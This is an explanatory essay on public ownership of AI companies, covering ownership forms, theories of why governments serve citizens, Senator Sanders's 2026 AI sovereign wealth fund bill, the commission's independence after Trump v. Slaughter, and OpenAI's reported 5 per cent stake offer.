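# Public ownership of AI: would governments that own it keep serving the people they govern?

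## What public ownership of AI means and why governments serve the governed

Public ownership of AI means that a state or another public body legally owns an AI company's shares, the models the company has trained, or the computers that run them. The idea is recent. The Stockholm political scientist Markus Furendal described his 2024 chapter on the arguments for it, *Collective ownership of AI*, as the first systematic discussion of the subject. By June 2026 the idea had become part of ordinary American politics. That month the Reuters columnist Mike Dolan noted that the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders wanted the government to take half of each big AI company, and that President Donald Trump thought he and Sanders were not far apart on economics.

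Supporters of public ownership want the public to share in AI's profits and have a say in the technology's direction. Some objections apply to any state shareholding: it may put off private investors, politicise the company and leave taxpayers with the losses. Another objection, more specific to AI, is that a government that earned its income from machines and used them to enforce its decisions might need its citizens less than governments do now, and might therefore serve them less well. Whether that worry is sound depends on what the state would own and why governments serve the people they govern.

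### What there is to own

AI in the broadest sense is, as Furendal points out, a set of mathematical and statistical methods. Nobody can own the methods themselves, only what engineers build with them. A frontier AI company (a developer of the most capable general models of the day, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind) has three assets that matter for public ownership.

One asset is the model weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. Anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model. The computers are another asset, though companies often rent them. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes the leading developers as deeply tied into contracts with cloud providers, so a state that bought the company might not get the machines. A third asset is the staff's knowledge of how to train the next model, which is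 expensive. Furendal cites one estimate of about 190 million dollars for training Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 and another of 630 million that includes salaries, and he infers that pay made up more than two thirds of the larger sum. Both figures are educated guesses, because companies keep the details secret. The staff's knowledge is also the hardest asset to take over, since researchers can resign. The Cairo Review makes this point about China, whose government could seize a company far more easily than Washington could but might still lose the laboratory's best people.

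AI matters to governments because it can do so many kinds of work. A model that can read, write, program and operate other software can draft a company's contracts, but it can also assess benefit claims or sort through intercepted messages for the state. Once the model exists, running another copy costs only the computing. It could therefore replace both private employees, whose wages the state taxes, and the state's own officials. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people might lose influence step by step, contrasts this with earlier technologies, which mainly made workers more capable. It identifies three contributions of citizens to the state that AI might displace: tax revenue, staff for the security services, and work in the legal system. This is a forecast, and the worry about public ownership depends on it being at least partly right.

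### Title, control, access and use

The word "ownership" is used loosely for four different things. Title is the legal right to hold an asset, sell it and take the income from it. Control is the power to make decisions about an AI system, such as what to train next and when to release it. Access is the practical ability to run or inspect the system. Use is what people do with the system and whom they do it to.

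In ordinary business, different people often hold title, control and access. Shareholders in a large company hold title while its managers make the decisions. At Meta, as Furendal notes, a special class of shares lets the founder, Mark Zuckerberg, keep control of a company that many other people partly own. A paying customer has access without title or control. A legislature that bans an application restricts how a technology is used without owning it.

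A state can exert much control over an AI company without owning it. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* observes that the American government could use export controls and emergency economic powers to stop a company from moving its funds, equipment or model weights abroad. Neither route needs a vote in Congress, whereas nationalisation does. A state could also own every share in a company but bind itself by statute never to use the models for policing. Knowing whether a government owns an AI company therefore leaves most of the interesting questions unanswered. The Cairo Review similarly criticises the word "nationalization" and prefers to ask who has custody of a model, who may release it, who controls access and who makes the final decision.

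The state is also distinct from the public. Furendal warns that if citizens do not control the state, "collective" ownership can serve a small political elite.

The forms of ownership on offer give the state quite different bundles of these four things.

| Form | Title | Control | Access | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full nationalisation: the company or its assets pass to the state, by purchase or compulsion | All | All | All | The state decides, within its own laws |
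| Compulsory shareholding with votes: a law makes companies hand over shares | Part | A say in proportion to votes and board seats | None by itself | Influence through the board |
| Passive stake: shares that pay a return and carry no votes or board seats | Part | None | None | None |
| Golden share: a special share with a veto | One share | A veto over named decisions | None by itself | Only where the veto covers it |
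| Public option: a publicly built or funded service beside private ones | Usually the public model; nothing in private companies | The public model only | The public model only | The state sets terms for the public model only |
| Soft nationalisation: growing state control through contracts, security rules and legal orders | None | Partial and growing | Often, by contract or order | Often, through contract terms |

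A public option, in the definition Furendal borrows, is a service that the government provides to everyone at a reasonable fixed price, with some assurance of quality. If the public body also publishes the model's weights for anyone to download (open weights), it gives up most of its control over how the model is used, because strangers can then run it on their own machines. Soft nationalisation does not change who legally owns the AI. According to The Cairo Review, it is more likely in the United States than an outright takeover, which would raise questions about compensation, liability and the constitution that would be slow to resolve.

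In law, the passive stake is the safest arrangement in the table. S. Yash Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, recommends a similar arrangement, in which a separate public fund holds the shares, the ministries that regulate or buy AI stay out of the fund, and voting rights are capped or suspended. But he also recognizes that a government that profits from a company may investigate it less eagerly, and that one acting as shareholder, customer, regulator and competition authority all at once has an obvious conflict of interest. "None" in the table refers only to legal rights and doesn't account for these incentives.

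### Why governments serve the people they govern

Some rulers serve the people they govern because they are conscientious, but political theory has mostly looked for what would give other rulers a reason to do so too. Three such reasons matter for AI. Governments need the revenue that people's work produces, they need people to carry out their orders, and voters and courts can remove or restrain them.

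The argument from revenue treats taxation as a bargain. Collecting tax by force is costly, especially from people who can hide their wealth or move it elsewhere. A government that needs their money has to offer something in return, such as a parliament with power over spending. Bates and Lien (1985) modelled this bargain formally in *A Note on Taxation, Development and Representative Government*. In their model, a government's need for revenue lets particular private-sector groups gain control over public policy, and how much control each group gains depends on how easily it can escape the tax. The bargain may therefore favour merchants with mobile capital over peasants who cannot leave.

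Experimental evidence supports one part of the mechanism. *The participation dividend of taxation* describes a trial in a large Congolese city that randomised property tax collection across 356 neighbourhoods, where the state had never asked most residents for a formal tax. In the taxed neighbourhoods, compliance rose from 0.1 per cent to 11.6 per cent. Residents there also became more likely to attend the government's town hall meetings or send in evaluations of its work, by about 5 percentage points, or 31 per cent. Most of them still paid nothing, so the attempt to tax seems to have been enough to get people involved. The trial is evidence about what citizens demand, but it doesn't show whether a government then gives way to them, which the bargain also requires.

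Historians and political scientists also disagree about how the bargain began. Boucoyannis (2021), in *Taxation and Representative Practice*, argues that representation began as an obligation strong rulers imposed on their subjects, rather than as a concession by rulers who needed money, as the familiar story has it. Moore, in *Revenues, State Formation, and the Quality of Governance in Developing Countries*, finds the link between revenue and the shape of the state convincing for western Europe, but cautions against firm conclusions about developing countries today because their circumstances are so different. The same caution presumably applies to a state that gets its revenue from AI.

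The argument from obedience is older. In *Of the First Principles of Government*, the philosopher David Hume found it surprising that the few govern the many so easily, since the many are always stronger. He concluded that rulers depend entirely on opinion, meaning people's belief that the government is useful to them or has a right to rule. He thought this was true of despots too. A sultan of Egypt might drive his unarmed subjects like animals, but he had to persuade his mamluks, the soldiers who kept him in power, to follow him.

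In the twentieth century, the political theorist Hannah Arendt also observed that totalitarian rulers need secret police and informers, and she named robot soldiers as one development that could end this dependence. Commenting on her passage in Amor Mundi's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013), Roger Berkowitz notes that people must still build, program and maintain the machines, so no tyrant can rule entirely alone. But he adds that programmers and electricians can justify their work to themselves far more easily than people who have to arrest and kill dissenters.

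This protects the public indirectly. Hume's sultan had to satisfy his mamluks, who might have been happy to see everyone else ill-treated. A ruler's need for people who obey protects ordinary citizens to the extent that soldiers, police and clerks come from among them, share their sense of what is lawful, and will refuse or delay when an order violates it.

Most people would first say that governments serve the governed because leaders who don't can be removed from office. Selectorate theory is an attempt to explain precisely how this works. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) begins with two groups. The selectorate, of size S, is everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition, of size W, is the smallest number of them whose support the leader needs to stay in office. In a mass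 democracy, the selectorate is the electorate, and the voting rules fix the size of the coalition. In a dictatorship, the coalition may be a few dozen generals or party bosses.

A leader can spend on public goods, which benefit everyone, or on private goods such as bribes and monopolies, which benefit only her supporters. Suppose she has 1,000 dollars, and spending it all on a public good would be worth 20 dollars to each person in the country. If she needs 10 supporters, she can give them 100 dollars each, and they will prefer the cash. If she needs 100, she can give them only 10 dollars each, and they will prefer the public good. She is equally selfish in both cases, but once she needs more than 50 supporters, the public good is the better way to keep their support.

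The size of the selectorate also affects loyalty. A supporter who defects to a challenger cannot be sure of a place in the new ruler's coalition. In the model, the chance of getting one is the size of the winning coalition divided by the size of the selectorate (W/S). With 10 places and a selectorate of 1,000, the chance is one in a hundred, so supporters stay loyal and the leader can keep more of the money for herself. Where half of the voters make a winning coalition, the chance is about one in two, so supporters risk much less by defecting. Some critics objected to the statistics in later tests of the theory. Its originators accepted part of that objection but stood by the link between large coalitions and public goods.

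This model does not include courts, whose job is to hold a government to the law between elections and to protect people whose votes it does not need. But judges cannot enforce their own rulings, so a ruling takes effect only if officials comply.

Two of the same researchers later brought revenue into the theory. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, a government can spend no more than it takes in:

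R + N·r·f(g) ≥ p·g + W·z

The right side of the equation is spending, made up of public goods g at price p and private goods z for each of the W members of the coalition. The left side is income. N people pay tax at rate r on what they produce, and they produce more, f(g), when public goods are plentiful. R is "free" income, such as oil rents or foreign aid, which arrives whether or not citizens are healthy, educated and willing to work. Some public goods, such as free speech and free assembly, also make it easier to organise a revolt. A leader who fears a revolt can suppress those freedoms, which lowers tax receipts, or placate people with better government. The larger R is, the less suppression costs her. In their statistical tests, governments with plenty of free income responded to revolutionary pressure by cutting public goods and were more likely to become more authoritarian, while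 governments without it provided more public goods and democratised.

Profits from a state-owned AI company would belong in R to the extent that they did not depend on the work of the country's own people. What the state gains depends on the form of ownership. A passive stake brings it income but no machines to do the work of officials. Soft nationalisation can bring it those machines without the income, and full nationalisation brings both.

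### The dispute

People who fear public ownership think AI reduces a government's need for both its citizens' money and their help, and that votes and courts would not hold up long without those needs. *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that a state that loses income from its citizens will rely less on developing human skills and more on AI systems and their profits. The writers Drago and Laine call a similar claim the intelligence curse. Votes and courts also depend on people to carry them out. Clerks count the ballots, police enforce judgments, and soldiers refuse to help a president who has lost an election. If a government disregards a result, citizens can stop working, paying taxes or obeying, and governments respect results partly because they know citizens might do so. Without those sanctions, they argue, the constitution would depend on the good will of whoever controls the AI.

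Part of this argument has little to do with who owns the companies. *Position* (2026), which favours taxing AI use, predicts that once AI has displaced workers, states will raise most of their revenue by taxing AI capital and will likewise lose their reason to look after citizens. It calls for passing the tax before that happens. A state can come to depend on AI income as easily through taxes as through ownership. But a private company that pays most of the taxes can bargain with the state, as the capitalists in Bates and Lien do, while a company the state owns outright cannot.

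Others think votes, law and habit are enough to keep governments serving the people. Selectorate theory gives them some support, because voting rules determine how many supporters a democratic leader needs, and AI revenue alone does not change those rules. Hume also thought people grow attached to their old form of government and come to think it rightful simply because it is old. That habit would not obviously end when the treasury finds a new source of money. *AI and the Economy* (2026) predicts that growth from AI will enlarge the tax base and let governments pay for more schools, courts and health care without raising tax rates. This prediction concerns what governments could afford rather than what they would choose, but a government that still has to win elections would have strong reason to spend the money that way.

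Others agree that concentrated power is the problem but think it is more dangerous in private hands. Furendal finds this the most compelling case for collective ownership. Wealthy companies can lobby against rules they dislike, and they can deter elected politicians from even considering some decisions, as when a region cuts taxes to compete for investment. Redistributing the profits would leave that power in place, and a strong enough company could undermine regulation. He therefore concludes that the public may need to take part in the companies' decisions.

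The liberal answer, which Furendal also reports, is that the state and the market should stay separate so that political power does not reach too far into economic life. A company can lobby a government but has no police or army of its own, while a state that takes over an AI company already has both.

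## The Sanders bill for half of the largest AI companies

Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would require every large American AI company to be half owned by a sovereign wealth fund, which is an investment fund that a state owns. Most existing sovereign wealth funds grew out of income from oil or other natural resources. A public commission would vote the new fund's shares, and the public would receive a yearly payment. Sanders outlined the plan in early June 2026 in a *New York Times* article, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, and introduced it in the U.S. Senate on 18 June as the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*.

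### Which companies would pay, and how

The tax would apply to any corporation or partnership with more than 200 million dollars a year in revenue from AI data centres, AI hardware such as chips and servers, advanced robotics, or AI services. A company counts as providing AI services if it develops, distributes or sells a model whose training took at least 10²⁵ computing operations. The Treasury would adjust that figure each year as training became more efficient.

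These definitions cover many companies besides OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the ones Sanders names in his article. The libertarian magazine Reason, in *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026), lists Nvidia, Tesla, Waymo and Dell among those that would owe shares. (The payment would be yearly, not monthly as the headline says.) Reason also counts a company's income from all sources toward the threshold, but the bill counts only receipts from the AI businesses.

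Companies would pay in newly created shares. *An End to AI Competition*, from the American Action Forum, gives the example of a company with 100 shares. It would have to create 100 new shares, rather than hand over 50 existing ones, and give them all to the Treasury, which would then hold 100 out of 200. The company would pay no cash, but its existing shareholders would see their stake halved. Those shareholders include the state pension funds that Sanders mentions as a precedent for public shareholding. It is uncertain whether courts would accept this as a tax. The Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes but not to compensate people for taxes, so shareholders would surely argue that this was a taking.

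The Treasury would receive half of every class of share, so a founder could not keep control through special voting shares the way Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta. With half of the votes, the fund could defeat any resolution that needs a majority. It could not pass one if every other shareholder voted against it, but many small shareholders never vote, so it would probably win most votes. It would also elect as many directors to each board as its votes allowed.

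Sanders calls the tax "one-time", which is true only of the original shares. Whenever a company later issues more, including shares it gives to its staff, it must issue the same number again to the Treasury. Suppose a company worth 90 billion dollars, half of it owned by the fund, raises 10 billion from new investors. The company is now worth 100 billion, so the new investors get a tenth of it, and the fund must still hold half. That leaves 40 per cent for the earlier private shareholders, whose holding falls from 45 billion dollars to 40 billion. The fund's holding rises from 45 billion to 50 billion, a gain equal to half of the new money.

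This seems a more serious problem than the one the free-market R Street Institute raises in *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence*. R Street objects that the tax would consume receipts that unprofitable developers need for research. But the receipts only determine which companies must pay, and those companies keep the cash. They would instead lose cheap access to new capital and some of their ability to pay researchers in shares.

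Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to split off their AI operations. The separated company could not do business outside AI, invest in or lend to companies that do, share directors with them or be owned by one. Google, for example, could not keep Google DeepMind. R Street doubts that anyone could separate the AI operations cleanly, because AI is now part of almost every service these companies sell. It adds that their older businesses pay for much of the AI work. Without that subsidy, the separated companies would have to raise money from outside investors, which would trigger the tax on new shares.

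The bill also includes measures against evasion. A company that underpaid would face a penalty calculated as if the rate were 60 per cent. Large business customers would have to report their AI purchases to the tax authorities. A company that moved its legal home abroad would generally still owe the tax if its old shareholders kept most of the shares or its managers stayed in the United States.

### What the dividend would be worth

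Each year Congress could pay out 5 per cent of the fund's average market value, less running costs. The official summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* puts the fund at about 7 trillion dollars at the share prices of June 2026. The arithmetic is short:

0.05 × $7 trillion = $350 billion a year

$350 billion ÷ 340 million people ≈ $1,030 each

If share prices halved and stayed there, the fund would be worth 3.5 trillion dollars, and the payout would be 175 billion, or about 515 dollars each. The payout would fall gradually, because the formula averages the fund's month-end values. If prices halved in the middle of the year, the average would be 5.25 trillion and the payment about 770 dollars, before it fell to 515 the next year. The law itself might lower share prices. Reason expects that it would, and the tax on new shares gives investors good cause to pay less.

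"We're not going to lose any money," Sanders told the Associated Press, even if the AI bubble burst. His office likewise claims in a press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, that the companies would bear any losses. He is right in the narrow sense that the government would have paid nothing for its shares. But if a crash halved the fund's payouts, a family of four that had come to count on about 4,120 dollars would get 2,060. If Congress had committed the money to health care or housing, as the bill allows, it would have to find 175 billion dollars elsewhere or cut the programmes.

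The government might also face pressure to rescue a failing company. The bill forbids using the fund's money for this, though a later Congress could use other money. R Street compares the AI companies with government-sponsored enterprises, federally chartered companies whose debt carried a statement that the United States did not guarantee it. The government has repeatedly helped them anyway. Lenders who expected AI companies to get the same help would monitor them less carefully.

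A harder problem is that the fund would hold shares, not cash. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* reports that Sanders said the money would come from the companies' dividends, but acknowledged that many AI companies do not make a profit. The bill bars any payout that would require the fund to sell shares. A company also could not pay dividends to the fund alone, because private shareholders would own the other half of each class of share and would be due the same amount. To supply 350 billion dollars a year for the public, the companies would have to pay out 700 billion. If they paid less, Congress would have to reduce the public's payments or use taxes to make up the difference.

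Congress would also have to approve the spending. The bill authorises it to spend the money on direct payments and on services such as health care, education and housing, but leaves the division to later legislation. The bill is therefore closer to permitting these benefits than guaranteeing them, although Sanders's office describes them as guaranteed.

In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's revenue model, the fund's dividends would be free income, which reaches the government whether or not its citizens can work. At first this income would be too small to change much. Even a full payout would equal about 7 per cent of federal revenue, which is roughly 5 trillion dollars a year, so the government would still need its taxpayers. That could change if AI companies became many times more valuable while wages shrank, which is the scenario that worries people about AI income.

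### The claim to a share and the claim to a vote

Sanders's moral argument is that AI companies built their products from other people's work. They trained their models on books, songs, journalism, computer code and conversations, mostly without permission or payment. He therefore regards AI as a public resource, like oil under public land, and thinks the public should share in the earnings.

Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* answers that "influence does not create ownership", because all inventors use earlier inventions without owing society half of their companies. Sanders cites resource funds such as Norway's and Alaska's as models, but Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, quoted in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*, points out that those governments already owned or controlled the resource.

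A defender of the bill can reply that copying millions of works into a training set is more than being influenced by them, and that governments tax wealth all the time without claiming to own its source. This is a decent case for making AI companies pay something, but it doesn't justify taking half, or taking shares instead of cash. It also doesn't fit all the companies the bill covers, since Dell's servers are not made from copied works. Most of the people whose writing trained the models are not American, and for this reason Cecilia Rikap has called the idea a "nationalist trap" in the socialist magazine Jacobin.

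Sanders's argument about control explains more of the bill's design, because a tax could raise the money without giving the public any votes. He wants the votes so that the public can reject decisions that would hurt it, such as those that would put large numbers of people out of work. Shareholder power has some advantages over regulation. A director can learn of a plan before the company acts on it, and can object to something no existing rule covers.

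The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Its directors could put these goals ahead of the company's financial interests, and other shareholders could not sue them for doing so. The American Action Forum worries that directors with the same instructions at every AI company would end up coordinating the industry. The bill forbids the commission from using its votes in a way that coordinates competitors, but, as the Forum points out, it is hard to see how anyone would enforce this when all the directors share the same goals.

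For the most extreme dangers, Sanders relies on regulation rather than shareholder votes. In September he and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, as Cappelletti reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Their bill would pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy such systems, which would give the public a way to block them without owning shares in the companies.

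### What owning half might do to the government

In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, on the blog Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan E. Sanders share the senator's aims but expect public ownership to make the government serve the companies, rather than make the companies serve the public as supporters hope. They argue that a government that owned half of Nvidia would want it to sell more chips, and would be tempted to remove regulations, tolerate the exploitation of workers and users, and hold back competitors. They suspect some AI billionaires are open to the idea for this reason, since friendlier policy might be worth more to them than the shares they gave up. They would rather the government tax the companies and build a separate public model.

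They were answering the newspaper article, before the bill appeared, and the bill partly meets their objection. Solvency is the only financial goal among the commission's five, and it is a much lower bar than maximum profit. Taxes also give a government a stake in the industry it taxes, so their alternative would not remove the temptation. But the dividend restores the pressure for profit. R Street notes that the commission would have to restrain risky companies while delivering a payment that voters expected every year. A president approaching an election would have a strong incentive to keep that payment high, even if the companies took risks whose consequences came after the vote.

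Politicians might also use the shares for purposes that have little to do with safety or profit. In an earlier essay, the R Street Institute quotes reports in which the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, found that state-owned companies suffer from political interference and can be used for patronage and political finance. The quoted passages show that this happens, but not how often, or how state companies compare with private ones that lobby for favours.

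In R Street's more specific American example, the Trump administration used its golden share in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Sanders could reasonably say that a public shareholder exists to save jobs like these, and worker welfare is the first goal on his commission's list. But the example still shows how much a government can do with a single share. Half of the votes at every large AI company would give it many more opportunities to intervene, including in ways Sanders would not like.

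A worse danger than interference, according to David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, is that nationalisation would speed up a merging of companies and government that has already begun (Nusca, 2026, *David Sacks has concerns about government equity in AI companies*). Sacks wrote that conservatives who fear a digital currency run by the central bank should fear a "central government AI" more, because it would have even more power over information, decisions and behaviour. R Street points out that governments have used their control of earlier information technologies for censorship, surveillance and propaganda, and that an official with influence over an AI company could press it to change its models' answers.

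Sanders's bill differs in several ways from the system Sacks describes. The fund would own half of each of many competing companies, and private investors would own the other half. The bill doesn't give the police or the intelligence agencies access to any model. The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter. The government can also already bully companies it doesn't own. In R Street's own example of pressure on speech, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war and the jokes of late-night hosts.

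Even so, owning half would make the bullying easier, because a director sees the company's plans, whereas a regulator usually has to ask for them. "Public safety" is also vague enough that a commission loyal to the president could decide it required a model to report suspicious users or refuse to discuss a protest. The directors who pushed for this would have legal protection. The bill has no rule against using the models for surveillance, and the commission's goals include neither privacy nor free speech, although one of the seven seats is for a privacy expert.

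Some on the left doubt that the public would be in charge even if the commission behaved well. *Don't Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It*, in Jacobin, argues that state control is not popular control, and points out that Trump also favours a government stake. On this view, the people whose lives AI changes most should have the most say, especially workers whose jobs are at risk. The bill gives these workers very little say. One commissioner represents labour, but the Senate majority leader would draw up the list of candidates for that seat, and workers would not vote on it.

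Sanders answers that his bill is the best anyone could do for now. He is partly right. Elected politicians would choose the commissioners, whereas they don't choose the people who run AI companies today. It would also be very difficult to design a fair way for workers, users and the unemployed to govern dozens of companies directly. But this indirect control depends on the commissioners, and so do the parts of the bill that address R Street's and Sacks's arguments. If the president can tell the commissioners what to do, he controls the government's half of the votes.

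### Can the commission be independent?

The bill would limit the president's control over the commission. He would nominate its seven members, subject to Senate confirmation, but he would have to choose four from the Senate majority leader's lists and three from the House Speaker's. No more than four members could come from one party. Members would serve five-year terms. They could not own shares in AI companies, have worked for one in the two years before joining the commission, or join one for five years after leaving.

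Sanders's office describes the lists as bipartisan, but under the bill the minority party's senior committee members would have to be consulted about only five of the seats and could not submit names themselves. When one party controls both chambers, its leaders would write every list. They would still have to include some people from outside the party because of the cap of four, but these could be independents who agree with the party. The bill would also place the commission inside the Treasury and have it manage the fund in consultation with the Secretary of Labor, whom the president can fire at will.

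Most of its independence therefore depends on one sentence, which lets the president remove a commissioner "only for inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and so not merely for disagreeing with him. Congress used the same words to protect members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, as Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* records. The Supreme Court struck down the FTC's protection eleven days after Sanders introduced his bill.

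The case, *Trump v. Slaughter*, began in March 2025, when Trump dismissed the FTC commissioner Rebecca Slaughter, saying her service did not fit his administration's priorities. She sued and won in the district court, which relied on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 ruling that had allowed Congress to protect such officials from dismissal. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court overruled that precedent by six votes to three. Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency* explains that Congress may no longer restrict the president's power to dismiss the heads of agencies that exercise executive power. The majority reasoned, according to DLA Piper (2026), that the Constitution gives executive power to the president and makes him responsible for carrying out the laws, so he must be able to supervise and remove the officials who do this for him.

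Sanders's commission could survive only if a court decided that it did not exercise executive power. NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that Chief Justice John Roberts accepted that not every office Congress creates carries such power. His examples, though, were the courts and the Federal Reserve, the central bank. The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* reports that the Court also found, in a separate and narrow decision, that Trump had dismissed a Federal Reserve director without giving her a chance to argue her case. A lawyer for the commission could argue that it resembles a large investor more than a regulator. It would write no rules and prosecute nobody, and would vote its shares as any other shareholder does.

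The argument would probably fail. The commission would be part of a cabinet department, manage federal property and use its votes to pursue goals Congress set in law, which looks much like executing the law. It would also have little in common with a court or a central bank.

If the courts struck down the commissioners' protection from removal, the commission itself would probably remain. The Congressional Research Service, in *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, describes the ruling as invalidating the removal provisions for FTC commissioners, and the FTC still exists. Sanders's commissioners would keep their votes and board seats, but the president could fire them at will. The president can already fire the commissioners of the FTC this way, and the FTC would enforce the breakup of AI companies under the bill.

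The lists would still limit Trump. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the Speaker from January 2027 is likely to be Hakeem Jeffries and the Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer, both Democrats. If the bill were law, Trump could dismiss all seven commissioners but could not simply replace them with friends. He could, however, dismiss only those who opposed him. The bill sets no minimum number of commissioners for a decision, so the few who remained might try to keep voting the shares. The threat of dismissal alone might also be enough to make the commissioners comply.

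Roberts would call this democratic. He wrote that officials stay accountable to the president, and the president to the people, only if the president can remove those officials (Democracy Docket, *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers*). Sanders cannot entirely dismiss this argument, because he also wants the commission to answer to the public. But a president faces voters only every four years, and never again after his second election. Between elections, he could use the government's half of the AI companies to influence what voters read and hear. Congress could avoid this problem by taking nonvoting shares, though it would lose the control Sanders argues for, or by giving the votes to a body outside the executive branch.

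### Public opinion and the new Congress

Voters are worried about AI. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll from November 2026 in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres strongly influenced their choice of candidate. The Associated Press cites a Harvard poll from 2025 in which about 70 per cent of college students saw AI as a threat to their job prospects. Neither poll measures support for public ownership, since someone who fears for her job might prefer a tax, a ban or retraining. Sacks, who opposes Sanders's proposal, admitted that it resonated even with conservatives, but this was only his impression.

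The bill seems not to have advanced since Sanders introduced it on 18 June. BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists one sponsor and records no action after the bill's referral to the Senate Finance Committee that same day. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, and Sanders would then have to introduce it again.

Sanders would find a friendlier Congress. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, but most bills need 60 votes there. A special budget procedure lets a simple majority pass taxes and spending, though the commission and the splitting up of companies might not qualify. Trump could also veto the bill, and overriding him would take two thirds of both chambers. He has spoken warmly of making the public a "partner" in AI companies, so he might accept a much smaller stake. Sanders told the Associated Press that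 offers of around 5 per cent sounded like an attempt to buy off the public.

Sanders himself is putting other measures ahead of the fund. He told NPR that he plans several AI bills for the new year and wants a ban on superintelligence (McQue, 2026, *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*). Gioino (2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*) also expects him to try again in January for a pause and a ban. He is in line to chair the Senate's health and labour committee (RadarOnline, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Says 'Extremely Bold' Democratic Agenda Will Take on Oligarchy*), but tax bills like the one for the fund go to the Finance Committee. His post-election essay, *Winning the Midterms Is Not Enough*, calls for a 5 per cent wealth tax on billionaires that would pay working-class families 3,000 dollars a person. That is nearly three times the AI dividend,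 and it would not depend on AI companies making a profit.

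## Small government shareholdings in AI companies

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, reportedly offered the government 5 per cent of his company in 2026, much less than the half Sanders wants, and suggested that its main rivals give up the same share. By early December no AI developer seems to have handed over any shares. But the government has acquired stakes in dozens of other companies, and its deals with the chipmaker Intel and with U.S. Steel show how much influence a small holding can give it.

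### How the offer came about

In April 2026, OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* proposed a "public wealth fund" that would give every citizen a stake in the growth AI brings. The fund would invest in AI companies and in businesses that use AI, and could pay its returns directly to citizens. OpenAI called its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" and left open where the fund would get its money.

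Altman had suggested an answer elsewhere, as Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, recalls. Companies above a certain size would pay a yearly tax of 2.5 per cent of their market value, in shares. That would add up quickly. If the fund kept every share, then after n years it would own this fraction of each company:

1 − 0.975ⁿ

That is about 5 per cent after two years and 22 per cent after ten, so Altman's older idea was much closer to Sanders's than his recent offer is.

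Altman first took the idea of a government stake to the Trump administration in early 2025, according to a CNBC report cited by Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure*. Trump publicly took up the idea on 5 June 2026, a few days after Sanders announced his plan. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he told reporters (Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). He gave few details. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* describes his plan as voluntary, whereas Sanders proposed a tax. Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, noted that no legal mechanism existed for Trump's plan.

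The 5 per cent figure is less certain than any of this. It comes from a *Financial Times* report of 2 July, citing two unnamed people who knew of "early conversations" between OpenAI and the administration. According to the summary in *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* (Ziady, 2026), OpenAI's executives suggested that the leading American developers each put 5 per cent of their shares into a fund like the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests that state's oil income. The plan might need an act of Congress. It was unclear whether Anthropic, Google or Meta would agree, and neither OpenAI nor the White House immediately answered CNN's questions.

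In October Anthropic pledged at least 5 per cent of its shares to a public-benefit fund (Rao (2026), in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*). The pledge is a gift from the company and gives the state no shares. OpenAI has postponed its stock market listing until at least 2027.

Trump has expressed interest in a federal stake in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use. He said on 23 November that he would have "loved" a stake but didn't want to get sued, and then that it was "probably not too late". Unnamed White House officials told the news site Semafor that he was serious, although he had not yet raised the matter with Nvidia. His Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, argued against a stake because Nvidia does not need government aid (Townhall's *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (2026)).

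### What 5 per cent is worth

In March 2026 investors valued OpenAI at 852 billion dollars. If a fund held 5 per cent of the company and paid out 5 per cent of its holding each year, as Sanders's fund would, the sums would be:

0.05 × $852 billion = $42.6 billion

$42.6 billion ÷ 340 million people ≈ $125 each

0.05 × $125 ≈ $6 each a year

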